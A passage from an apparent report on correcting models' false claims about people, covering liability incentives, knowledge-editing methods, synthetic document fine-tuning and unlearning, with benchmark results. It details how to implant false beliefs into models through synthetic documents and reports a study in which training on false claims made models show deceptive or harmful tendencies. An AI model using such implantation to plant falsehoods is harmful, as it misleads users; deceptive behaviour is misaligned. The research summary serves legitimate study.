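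So far the parties have mostly fought over which court should hear the case. Google moved it to federal court in June 2025, and in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back because Google had missed a 30-day deadline. yam News found no state court ruling on the merits as of mid-November 2026.

### Does liability reward silence?

These suits mainly offer money, and a company can avoid paying by saying nothing about the plaintiff. Liability can therefore give companies more reason to block or refuse questions about a person than to answer them truthfully, and a rough calculation shows when it does.

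Suppose that a company earns one cent from each answer about a person, and that each damaging falsehood costs it an average of $200 in legal fees and settlements. Answering is then profitable only if fewer than one answer in 20,000 contains such a falsehood. Notice raises the $200 average because it makes fault easier to prove. The company can respond by correcting the error, for, say, $50 in review costs, or by blocking the name, which costs almost nothing beyond the lost revenue. If people ask about Hanne Brekke, the vet, 300 times a year, blocking her name loses the company $3 a year, and a correction would take almost 17 years to pay for itself. If they ask about Starbuck a million times a year, blocking his name loses $10,000 a year, so correcting the error is much cheaper, provided that the correction works.

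The argument is therefore strongest for private people, who are also the least likely to have a public record that could correct the model. Google's withdrawal of Gemma and OpenAI's block on Brian Hood's name both fit the argument. Walters is a counterexample, because OpenAI left his name unblocked while he was suing.

Walters's defeat also suggests that companies could warn users that any answer may be wrong, which is easier than blocking or correcting answers. The outcome does encourage companies to be open about their products' faults, as AEI, an American think tank, argues, but a general warning doesn't tell Wolf River's customers which sentence is false. Eric Goldman's blog points out that if such warnings are enough to defeat liability, lawsuits of this kind are pointless. A warning should count for less once a company knows that a particular claim is false, but no court has decided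 this in any of the three cases.

Negligence law could still encourage companies to correct errors, because it compares them with others in their field. Starbuck alleges that rival chatbots check public sources and refused to repeat Google's accusations. If some providers routinely investigate complaints and retest their models, a provider that does neither will look careless. Walters lost partly because he had no such comparison. According to Goldman's blog, one drawback is that OpenAI is large enough to set the standard by which courts would judge it.

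Unlike a German fine, damages go to the person harmed, which gives people a reason to check whether the model repeats the false claim and to keep proof if it does. But that reason is weak unless the losses are large enough to justify a lawsuit. Hood gave up his planned case against OpenAI mainly because of the cost.

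## Editing one fact in the weights

Brian Hood wanted ChatGPT to describe him as the whistleblower in the Australian bribery case, but OpenAI blocked his name instead. Knowledge editing aims to make the correction he asked for. An engineer writes the false claim as a subject ("Brian Hood"), a relation ("role in the bribery case") and an object ("convict"), then supplies the correct object ("whistleblower"). A program then calculates a small change to the model's weights that should replace the old object with the new one without changing anything else.

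The best-known methods, called locate-then-edit, find the part of the model that recalls the fact and change only the weights there.

### A layer as a memory

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. In each layer, every token has a vector, a list of numbers that encodes information about the text so far. Attention modules copy information from one token to another, and feed-forward modules then process each token's vector separately. A feed-forward module contains two matrices. The first, followed by a simple non-linear function, turns the incoming vector into a longer vector k. The second, W, turns k into an output v = Wk, which the model adds to the token's vector.

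Locate-then-edit methods treat W as a memory that maps a key k to a value v. At the last token of "Brian Hood", k represents the subject and Wk represents the information the model has stored about him. Attention modules in later layers copy the relevant part to the end of the sentence, where the model produces the next word.

Meng, Bau and colleagues provide the main evidence for this picture in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times on each of 1,000 factual statements. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its normal value. Restoring the vector at the last token of the name in layer 15 recovered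 8.7 points. The feed-forward modules accounted for most of this effect, peaking at 6.6 points compared with 1.6 for attention.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same location in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. But the layers where edits worked best only partly matched those identified by tracing, so they chose which layers to edit by testing them. The idea that a fact is stored in one place is therefore a useful approximation, and may not be exactly true.

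### From ROME to AlphaEdit

Meng and colleagues used this picture to develop ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which stores one new fact in one matrix:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

W is the old matrix and Ŵ the edited one. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, and the raised −1 marks an inverse matrix. The key k is an average over 50 short random texts that end with "Brian Hood". The program adjusts the new value v until a model that uses v at this point completes "Brian Hood's role in the case was" with "whistleblower". The numerator of Λ is the difference between what the memory should return and what it returns now. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. C records which directions are most common in other subjects' keys, and multiplying by C⁻¹ shifts the change away from those directions.

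While searching for v, ROME also penalises changes in how the model completes "Brian Hood is a". This normally preserves the model's other information about a person. For Hood, it could hinder the correction, because "convicted criminal" is one of the completions he wants to change.

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, makes many edits at once:

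Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

Δ is the change to add to W. Each column of K₁ is the key of one edited fact, and the matching column of R is the gap between its new value and its current one. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over sample text, multiplied by a weight λ (typically 15,000). A larger λ protects old memories more strongly. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters). *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT have the same goal, but ROME requires the memory to return the new value exactly, while MEMIT finds the best compromise between new and old facts.

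Researchers now use both mainly as baselines. A common starting point for newer work is AlphaEdit, from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*:

Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹.

Kₚ contains the keys of facts changed by earlier edits, and the identity matrix I keeps the change small. Fang and colleagues collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and find the directions in which these keys have almost no component (the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalues below 0.01). P, which distinguishes this method from others, removes all other directions from the change. This makes ΔK₀ = 0, so (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, and the memory returns the same values as before for every protected fact.

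### A worked example with two people

Suppose that keys and values consist of only two numbers, where real models use thousands. The first number of a key is 1 for anybody connected with the bribery case, and the second is 1 only for Hood. Hood's key is therefore (1, 1), and the key of a colleague whom a court convicted is (1, 0). In a value, the first number stands for "convict" and the second for "whistleblower". The matrix

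W = [1 0; 0 0]

(rows separated by a semicolon) copies the first number of the key and drops the second. It returns (1, 0), "convict", for both men.

Hood's value should be (0, 1), so the gap is (−1, 1). The simplest repair ignores all other keys and sets Δ to the gap times kᵀ, divided by kᵀk = 2. This gives Δ = [−0.5 −0.5; 0.5 0.5]. The edit correctly changes Hood's value to whistleblower, but it also moves the colleague's value to (0.5, 0.5), halfway to whistleblower.

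ROME uses C to limit this damage. If the sample text contains nine keys equal to (1, 0) and one equal to (0, 1), then C = [9 0; 0 1] and C⁻¹k = (1/9, 1). Λ is 0.9 times the gap, and the change becomes [−0.1 −0.9; 0.1 0.9], so the colleague's output moves by only a tenth of the gap.

| Method | Hood's new value | Colleague's new value |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest repair | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| ROME | (0, 1) | (0.9, 0.1) |
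| MEMIT, with C₀ = C | (0.47, 0.53) | (0.95, 0.05) |
| AlphaEdit, protecting (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |

MEMIT moves Hood only about halfway because it gives weight to the stored keys. A smaller λ would bring its result closer to ROME's. AlphaEdit leaves the colleague unchanged. It also moves Hood halfway, but only because the matrix I is large compared with such short keys. Replacing I with 0.01 × I would move Hood to (0.01, 0.99) and still leave the colleague unchanged.

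AlphaEdit works here because Hood's key has a component that no protected key uses. If his key were also (1, 0), P would reduce it to zero and the edit would do nothing.

### Storing edits beside the model

Other methods leave the weights unchanged. GRACE adds a lookup table to one layer. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes this table as a codebook. Each entry contains the internal vector of a question the model got wrong, a replacement vector that leads to the right answer, and a radius. If the vector of a new question lies within an entry's radius, the layer outputs the replacement. Otherwise the model runs as it would without the edits.

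The radius determines how broadly a correction applies. Suppose the entry for "What was Brian Hood's role in the bribery case?" is at (1, 1) with a radius of 0.3. A slight rewording at (1.1, 0.9) is 0.14 away, so it gets the corrected answer. "Did Brian Hood go to prison?" might be at (0.6, 1.2), which is 0.45 away, so it would get the old answer. A larger radius would cover this question but might also cover questions about the colleague.

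WISE stores its edits in a copy of one feed-forward matrix instead of a table. For each question, a routing rule selects either the original matrix or the copy.

Both designs make it easy to restore the original model, and GRACE also lets a provider withdraw a single correction. But the vectors in GRACE's table are meaningful only within one model, so each new model would need a new table.

### Success on errors that models really make

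Early benchmarks made editing look better than it was, partly because they weren't limited to questions the model got wrong to begin with. Huang and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, correctly answered 37 to 61% of the questions in three common datasets before any editing.

HalluEditBench was built by turning 143,557 facts from the public database Wikidata into questions and keeping those that a model answered wrongly. This produced more than 12,000 errors for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Seven correction methods were then tested on about 2,000 errors per model. One form of fine-tuning had scored almost 100% on older datasets but corrected only about 60% of the real errors in two of the models, and MEMIT's results dropped similarly. ROME did somewhat better than MEMIT. GRACE did best, ahead of putting the right fact in the prompt.

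This ranking holds only for the exact question used in the edit. When Huang and colleagues reworded the questions, reversed them or made them multiple-choice, models edited with GRACE did worse than unedited ones. Every method except putting the fact in the prompt either helped a little or did harm. In Hood's case, a provider could show him a corrected answer to his original question while people who worded it differently still got the false one.

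The unedited models also answered some of the reworded questions correctly, even though they had answered the original wrong. Some of these errors were therefore not model beliefs in the sense used here, and the benchmark probably includes both learned errors and guesses.

Another problem is how researchers score the answers. For *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets. They edited models on the questions the models had failed, starting from a fresh copy each time. Under the usual scoring, six methods succeeded about 96% of the time. When Llama 2 7B had to answer as it would for a user, the average success rate was 38.5%.

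Most of the difference comes from two testing practices. One is teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the correct earlier words of the answer at every step. If the right answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model starts with another name, the test still inserts "Horacio" and checks whether "Coppola" comes next. The other is cutting off the output at the length of the right answer. If that answer is "whistleblower" and an edited model writes "whistleblower, whom a court later convicted of bribery", the test scores only the first word and counts the edit as a success.

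Success rates varied widely around the 38.5% average. GRACE succeeded in 1.2% of cases and WISE in 21.6%, mainly because the models added false information after the right answer. The other four methods averaged 52%, and ROME reached 69% on the newer Llama 3 8B, or 57% with paraphrased questions. GRACE's low score is consistent with its first place in HalluEditBench, which repeated the question from the edit. When Yang and colleagues put an instruction in front of the question, as real users often do, GRACE's score on Llama 3 fell from 99.8% to 41.2%, even under otherwise lenient scoring.

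### Thousands of edits to one model

A provider that handled requests as they arrived would edit the same model repeatedly, and ROME and MEMIT soon stop working well under those conditions. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that GPT-J's accuracy on neighbouring facts fell steadily as MEMIT made up to 2,000 edits one at a time. The model also lost earlier edits, and ROME made it lose almost three times as many. Yang and colleagues found that the average success rate dropped to about 10% after 1,000 successive edits.

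AlphaEdit keeps working after more edits than MEMIT does. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, Fang and colleagues found that the model assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. This is an easy test, since a model that chose at random would score 50%. The score on neighbouring facts, which the edits should not have changed, fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. The mathematical guarantee didn't prevent this because it covers only the facts in the Wikipedia sample and because P treats small eigenvalues as zero.

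Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these figures and continued to 10,000 edits. The table gives the share of cases where the new answer was more probable than the old one.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
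| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

All four models were at chance level after 5,000 edits. GPT-J then recovered almost completely, but Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the recovery was real or came from the way they measured it. Llama 3 8B also lost general abilities. Its score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1, and it became worse at distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones.

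Their study also found that edited models wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, while the probability scores still looked excellent. A fault in the published code explained part of this, but the problem remained after they replaced that code. The method worked on Qwen2.5 but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, which arrange their layers differently. A provider would therefore have to retest it for each new model design.

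If a tenth of the correction requests OpenAI received in 2024 had been about false statements in answers, and the company had edited its model for each one, it would have made more than 5,000 edits within eight months.

A provider might avoid this by keeping a list of all accepted corrections and applying the whole list at once to a clean copy of the model, instead of editing an already edited one. Meng and colleagues similarly used MEMIT to put 10,000 facts into GPT-J at once. The model then answered 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of the paraphrases correctly, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0 to 26.6%. With ROME, which made the same edits one after another, those figures were 21.0, 19.6 and 0.9%. Like a blocklist, a list of subjects, relations and objects would also outlast the model, because the provider could calculate new keys and values for the next one.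 But the 96.7% comes from the kind of test that Yang and colleagues criticise, on a small model from 2021, so a realistic figure would probably be much lower.

### Several corrections about one person

Suppose the model is also wrong about Hood's employer. ROME and MEMIT calculate the key from the subject's name alone, so both corrections have the same key. MEMIT excludes requests that contradict each other, such as two different answers about Hood's role, but it allows two requests about different facts.

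If MEMIT makes both edits in one batch, it looks for a single change that fits two different gaps, r₁ and r₂, at the same key. The best compromise is their average, (r₁ + r₂)/2, so each correction arrives at no more than half strength. AlphaEdit has a different problem when the edits come one after the other. Its formula protects the keys of earlier edits, and Hood's key is now one of them. For a new gap r and n earlier edits to the same person, the method minimises

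‖x − r‖² + n‖x‖²,

where x is the change in what the memory returns for Hood. The solution is x = r/(n + 1). A second correction gets half its intended effect and a fifth only 20%, even before the matrix I reduces it further. These results follow from the formulas when the keys coincide exactly. In a real model the effects of several layers could soften them or make them worse.

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaEdit*, offer a more general account of how edits interfere. They write each edit i as a product αᵢβᵢᵀ. For a subject with key k, the edit adds (βᵢᵀk)αᵢ to the output, so β determines which subjects trigger it and α determines what it adds. The interference with edit e is

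noiseₑ = Σ (kₑᵀβᵢ)(αᵢᵀαⱼ)(βⱼᵀkₑ),

summed over all pairs of edits (i, j) except (e, e). Their experiments show that AlphaEdit triggers the wrong edits much less than MEMIT does, but that its performance still declines as edits accumulate. DeltaEdit therefore also makes each new α nearly perpendicular to the earlier ones, which brings αᵢᵀαⱼ close to zero for different edits.

This should help when the edits concern many different people. It helps less with Hood, because the sum also contains the i = j terms, (kₑᵀβᵢ)²‖αᵢ‖², which don't depend on the angle between edits. These terms are small when edit i concerns somebody else, but can be large when it concerns Hood.

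The better solution is probably to combine all the corrections about a person in one edit. A model already retrieves many facts about each subject from one key, so a single value for Hood could contain both his role and his employer. The provider would have to recalculate this value whenever Hood sent another request.

Combining edits doesn't help when two people share a name. Hanne Brekke the vet and another Hanne Brekke have the same key, so an edit for one changes the answers about both. An engineer could use a longer subject, such as "Hanne Brekke, the vet in Bergen", to get a different key, but the edit might not work for a customer who types only the name.

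### Consequences that don't follow

A person who accepted that Hood was the whistleblower would conclude that no court sentenced him and that he belongs on a list of people who exposed corruption. Edited models mostly don't draw such conclusions. In HalluEditBench, models usually did worse after editing than before on questions that required one or more further steps from the edited fact, except when the right fact was in the prompt.

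This is partly because an edit made with these methods takes effect when the model processes Hood's name. A request to name Australian whistleblowers doesn't contain his name, so the edit has no effect until the model has already produced it.

Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) try to write an edit's consequences into the weights too, using a method called K-Edit. They look up facts connected to the edit in a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. After an edit that changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, for example, they add another that completes "The spouse of the United Kingdom's prime minister is" with "Akshata Murty". On 3,000 questions that took two to four steps, GPT-J got 14.5% right with K-Edit and 8.1% with MEMIT alone. The unedited model had answered 43.4% correctly according to the old facts, so most of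 its ability to reason from them did not carry over to the new ones. About half of the gain remained when the researchers left out the connections that the questions asked about, which suggests that the extra edits help with more than the facts they contain.

K-Edit depends on a database that includes the subject. Wikidata has plenty of entries linked to prime ministers, but probably none for Brekke, so someone would have to write out by hand what follows from her licence being valid.

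In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-32B, a stronger model that can reason at length before it answers. The edits described changes such as a company's new chief executive, and the new office-holders were fictional, so the model could not have known them already. When it answered immediately, the model recalled 90 to 97% of the facts edited with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, but correctly answered only 3 to 4% of the questions that depended on them. When it reasoned step by step first, it recalled only 5% of the edits made with ROME, 10% with MEMIT and 18% with AlphaEdit. This is a serious problem for locate-then-edit methods, because many current models reason this way before they answer.

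Gao and colleagues propose teaching a model a new fact through further training. They write a short background story around the fact and have the model generate questions that require the fact as an intermediate step. One copy of the model answers these questions with the story in its context, and they train another copy to give the same answers, mostly without the story. The trained copy correctly answered about 94% of the questions that depend on the new fact, with or without step-by-step reasoning.

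The method was less reliable for implausible claims, such as that Japan's official language is Swedish. After training on final answers alone, accuracy on questions that depend on the new fact was 89.0% when the model answered directly, but 43.6% when it reasoned first. In one case it recalled the new fact, labelled it fictional and returned to the old one. Training on the reasoning as well raised accuracy with reasoning to 83.0%. A true correction should be easier to train, since much of the model's existing training data about Hood may support it. Hood could also supply the background story himself, because a request that explains how he reported the bribes contains more useful training material than the single word "whistleblower".

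### What an edit can do for a guess

Even if ChatGPT only guesses Max Schrems's birthday, an engineer can write the true date into the weights using the same formulas as for any other edit. It may be harder in practice. *AnyEdit* (Jiang, Fang et al., 2025) found that MEMIT succeeded less often when the unedited model assigned the desired answer a low probability. A date that the model never learned is improbable by definition, but the difficult cases in the experiment were mostly code and mathematics, which are also more complicated than a date. Edits also failed for long answers, especially those above about 100 tokens, so an engineer could insert Schrems's birthday more easily than a paragraph about Hood's part in the case.

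Google's models allegedly invented a series of people accusing Robby Starbuck. He needs a model that stops inventing accusations, and he has no fact to insert.

The closest experiment concerns software packages, which are ready-made pieces of code. Models often recommend packages that don't exist. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, chose requests that led to invented names in more than half of a model's answers and edited three models on sets of 50 such requests. With MEMIT, the share of Llama 3.1's answers that contained an invented package fell only from 83% to 73%. ROME reduced it to 16%, but the share of answers with at least one real package also fell, from 82% to 1%, because the model had mostly stopped recommending packages. For Starbuck, this outcome would be much like a block on his name that nobody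 could switch off.

Their own method, BOUND, trains small additions to the most relevant parts of the model, so it is closer to further training than to ROME. It raises the probability of real packages, lowers that of invented ones and penalises other changes. On the edited requests, it reduced the share of Llama 3.1's answers with invented packages to 32%, and 87% of answers still contained a real package. On requests that had not been used for editing, the share with invented packages fell from 84% to 40%. The benefit was much smaller when the models wrote whole programs. The proportion of invented packages then fell by 12.8% on average.

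BOUND suits guesses better because it changes a general tendency, and 50 examples improved the answers to hundreds of other requests. Similarly, complaints from a few dozen people could help a provider reduce invented accusations against everyone. But Liu and colleagues could check every package name against a public register, whereas no register lists everything that private people have not done.

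No large provider is publicly known to use knowledge editing for correction requests. Amazon researchers developed K-Edit but tested it on benchmark questions, not on complaints from real people. OpenAI did not include knowledge editing among the remedies it described to the Canadian regulators. Leaving it out is sensible for now, given the results for successive edits and for models that reason before they answer.

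## Correcting a belief by further training or unlearning

"Retraining a model" can mean three operations. A developer can train a new model from scratch on corrected data, which produces entirely new weights. It can continue training the existing model on a small amount of extra text. Or it can use unlearning, a form of further training that lowers the probability of certain answers.

In the case of Hanne Brekke, the fictional vet, a new model trained from scratch might not have the false article in its training data. Further training would train the present model on many texts in which her licence is valid. Unlearning would stop the present model from mentioning the suspension but would not teach it the correct fact. Unlike the locate-then-edit methods, none of the three requires an engineer to work out where the model stores the fact.

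### Writing documents that take a fact for granted

Synthetic document fine-tuning imitates the way a model learned its other facts, from many different texts that treat them as known. Slocum and colleagues carried it out in four steps:

1. Describe, in several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true, with background and consequences.
2. Have a language model list types of document that could exist in that world, think of specific documents of each type, write them and revise them.
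3. Put a short tag in front of every document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
4. Train the model to predict the text of the documents and pages, but not the tag.

For Brekke, the documents might include a list of clinics that accept new patients, a farmer's account of a sick herd and the minutes of a veterinary conference. They would mention her work in passing rather than argue that she has a licence. Models trained without the tag and the web pages raised the claim in conversations that had little to do with it, and including both prevents this.

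Slocum and colleagues normally used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens for each claim, though models usually began to adopt a claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. When the researchers replaced the documents with paraphrases of the original description, models still answered direct questions well but used the claim much less in indirectly related tasks. Brekke needs varied documents because a farmer who asks for a list of vets never asks about Brekke's licence.

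Consistency among the documents and a clear statement of the claim mattered a great deal, while a realistic appearance and quotations from well-known institutions hardly mattered. A letter from the licensing authority may therefore persuade the employee who reviews Brekke's request but have no special effect as training text.

### How deep the implanted beliefs went

*Believe It or Not* covered 24 false claims of four kinds, mostly implanted one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to the BRICS group in January 2025. Others described earlier events that could have happened but didn't, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. The third kind were plausible-sounding technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The last kind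 were plainly absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

Slocum and colleagues compared synthetic documents with two methods that require fewer resources. The first was to place a persuasive instruction before each conversation, using the best of 20 written by another model. The second was AlphaEdit, for which they split each description into single-sentence facts.

AlphaEdit did badly on almost every test. It often changed one detail without producing a coherent belief, and making many more edits per fact didn't help. Instructions worked well as long as nobody questioned the claim. Models given a persuasive instruction used the claim in coding tasks and rough estimates, but often abandoned it when another model argued against it for four turns.

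Models trained on documents used the claims about as widely and mostly kept them under pressure. They kept the claims when told that their recent training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles. Training in English also changed their answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

Longer reasoning also made little difference. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens about whether the implanted claims made sense, and it changed its position in at most 10% of cases. Gao and colleagues found that the same model failed to recall most changes made by locate-then-edit methods after reasoning. The two experiments used different facts, but the gap is large enough to favour training on documents over locate-then-edit methods for models that reason before they answer.

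The researchers also examined the models with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors and predict whether it represents a statement as true. Ordinary probes classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. In a stricter test, the researchers used a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true implanted facts, and trained the probes specifically to separate falsehoods from truths. These probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the ones about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

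The main failure was with absurd claims, which models often abandoned under scrutiny. Training on more documents helped only partly. A model can also learn a plausible claim but not use it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reports in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* that its models often recalled a fact when asked but ignored it in tasks where it mattered. It got better results by dropping the tag, and sometimes the web pages, although both were meant to keep the claim out of unrelated conversations. A provider would have to balance getting the model to use the information about Brekke's licence when listing vets against keeping it out of answers to people asking about cats.

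### From planted falsehoods to true corrections

Nearly all these experiments implant falsehoods, because researchers want to know whether they can change what a model believes, and a planted falsehood makes the change easy to see. A correction request asks for a falsehood to be replaced with the truth, but the training procedure doesn't depend on which claim is true. If a model already believes that Brekke was suspended, teaching it that the licence is valid also means replacing an existing belief with a new one.

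The false golf story is therefore a better guide to her case than the law of gravity. It contradicts some of the training data but nothing fundamental, and synthetic documents implanted claims of this kind well. Slocum and colleagues also found that the probability a model gave a claim before training was a good predictor of success, explaining about 60% of the variation on most tests. A model should easily come to believe that an obscure vet's licence is valid.

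A true correction should also have some advantages that a planted falsehood lacks. Other pages may mention Brekke treating animals in 2017, and a model that searches the web will find support for the correction. But the experiments didn't measure these advantages. The 20 true facts in the probe test served as a comparison and didn't replace errors that the model had learned. The experiments also didn't test whether a model can learn a fact about one Hanne Brekke without applying it to another.

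One result suggests that training documents written to correct a belief should not mention the error. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Models still learned all but the absurd claims. A document that begins "Reports of Brekke's suspension were wrong" may similarly strengthen the link between her name and a suspension. This is an extrapolation, because the documents in the study asserted the false claims below the notice, while this one denies the claim. Still, a provider can avoid the risk by describing what is true without mentioning the error.

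Training a model to make a statement it doesn't believe can also affect its behaviour elsewhere. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to harmless questions, then asked it unrelated questions designed to reveal harmful or deceptive tendencies. The model showed such tendencies in 4% of its answers after training on slightly wrong mathematics, and in more than 60% after training on the most wrong mathematics.

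They then changed 12 facts from recent news, one per model. The more strongly a model still represented the original fact internally, the more misaligned it became, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. In 11 of the 12 cases, models that learned the new claim from a coherent story about a world in which it was true were less misaligned than models trained under an order to assert it and never admit that it was false.

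Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that a true update looks like a false fact to a model that has learned otherwise. They didn't test true updates, so we don't know how large the risk is for corrections. It is probably small for Brekke, because a model is unlikely to hold a belief about her firm enough to survive training on thousands of documents. It would be larger for a widely repeated error about a famous person. In both cases, their results favour giving the model a full account of what happened over just instructing it to say that the licence is valid.

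### Damage to other facts

Training on synthetic documents can make a model worse at telling real things from fictional ones. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, tested this by asking models whether various people, companies and products were real or fictional. Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real before the training and 55% after it, although the documents were not about him. They call this reality drift. It would be an unwelcome side effect in a system for correcting errors about people, since a model that accepts invented names as real may also be more likely to invent facts about people.

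The damage seems to occur because developers apply the documents to a finished chatbot, which disturbs the later training that taught it to behave as an assistant. Nutter and colleagues instead train a copy of the base model, which has not had that later training, and record the change in its weights, Δ. They add this change to the finished model:

θ_new = θ_finished + Δ.

With this method, called grafting, Qwen3-14B assigned a 25% probability to Harry Potter being real. In a separate test with five false claims, grafting implanted the claims slightly less strongly than ordinary training (82 versus 93 out of 100), but it avoided 73% of the reality drift on made-up names and 94% of the loss in general ability.

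Grafting also helps corrections persist, because a provider can store Δ and add it to each later version built on the same base model. A new base model has different weights, so the provider would have to train on the saved documents again.

The training documents could also introduce new false beliefs, because the model that writes them invents details to make them varied. Apollo Research at one point found 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in its synthetic text. In a real correction, an invented colleague of Brekke's could share a name with an actual vet in Bergen, and the training might create a false belief about that vet. The provider could limit the writing model to details that Brekke supplied and have software check the documents for other names. This would make the documents less realistic, but realism had little effect on learning.

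### How a model learns to forget

Most unlearning methods minimise the sum of two terms:

average of ℓ_forget(y | x) over the forget set + λ × average of ℓ_retain(y | x) over the retain set.

Here x is a question and y is an answer. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set contains other material it should keep. A larger λ protects the retained material more strongly.

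The simplest choice for the first term is gradient ascent. Ordinary training minimises −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. Gradient ascent minimises log p instead, which makes the answer less likely. Because log p has no lower limit, training keeps lowering it even after the answer has become very improbable, and the damage spreads to the rest of the model. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives an extreme example in which a model trained with gradient ascent replied "always always always" to questions about authors it should have remembered and to questions about world facts. Its forgetting scores looked excellent because it no longer produced any right answers.

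Negative preference optimisation (NPO) fixes this by using

ℓ_forget = (2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where p₀ is the original model's probability for the answer and β is a positive constant. At the start, when p = p₀, it pushes the answer down exactly as hard as gradient ascent does. With β = 1, the push falls to about 2% of that strength once the answer has become a hundred times less likely.

A related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers to train the model to prefer one to the other. In refusal training, the developer replaces the answers in the forget set with "I do not know the answer" and trains the model on the edited set in the usual way.

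These methods treat every word of an answer alike, even when the model needs to forget only one, such as the title in "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*". In *What Should LLMs Forget: Reinforcement Unlearning of Knowledge Associations*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) penalise the model only for the words that express the fact and reward it for refusing. They also spread its probability over many possible answers and give extra protection to the related facts most likely to be damaged. This improved the combined forgetting score by up to 30.5% over the best earlier method, with comparable retention.

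### Invented authors and real celebrities

*TOFU* (2024) is a controlled test of unlearning that uses 200 fictional authors and 20 questions about each. Researchers first train a model on all the authors, then have it unlearn 1, 5 or 10% of them. Because the authors don't exist, the researchers can train a second model without any information about the forgotten ones and compare the two. The main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test for differences between the two models. A value near 1 means the test found no difference (*Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, 2024).

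*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 on the 1% task, in which the model must forget two authors. On the larger tasks, competing methods mostly produced nonsense. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) compares methods on the 10% task and on a batch of ten real people, and finds that among the strongest methods, only its own avoids a major loss of general usefulness.

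Forgetting a real person is a different problem because a model has read about them in many places. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, built a test around 200 celebrities, with 13,131 questions about them and 11,379 about related facts that the model should keep. For example, a model that has to forget Stephen King should still know who played the lead in the film of *The Shining*. They gave each method only the person's name and had the model write its own forget set. The table gives each method's scores for Llama 3 8B, averaged over 100 people forgotten one at a time. The first two columns show how much of the right answer appears in the reply.

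| Method | About the person (lower is better) | Related facts (higher is better) | General knowledge (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 79.6 | 90.7 | 53.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 12.8 | 55.7 | 48.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 | 52.5 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 41.2 |
| DPO | 41.9 | 55.2 | 25.8 |
| Refusal training | 33.1 | 67.4 | 59.3 |

Every method that forgot a lot about the person also lost related facts. Refusal training mostly taught the model not to answer questions, although it looks good on general knowledge. When Jin and colleagues gave the model fill-in-the-blank sentences instead of questions, it still scored 72.7, compared with 85.9 before the training.

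Newer results on the same test show a better balance but don't resolve the problem. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) reports one experiment on a model with 3 billion parameters in which the median score fell by 31.6 points for the people the model was meant to forget and by 7.3 points for related facts. But the scores for some of those people hardly changed, and the scores couldn't be used to tell a model that gave vague answers from one that refused almost everything.

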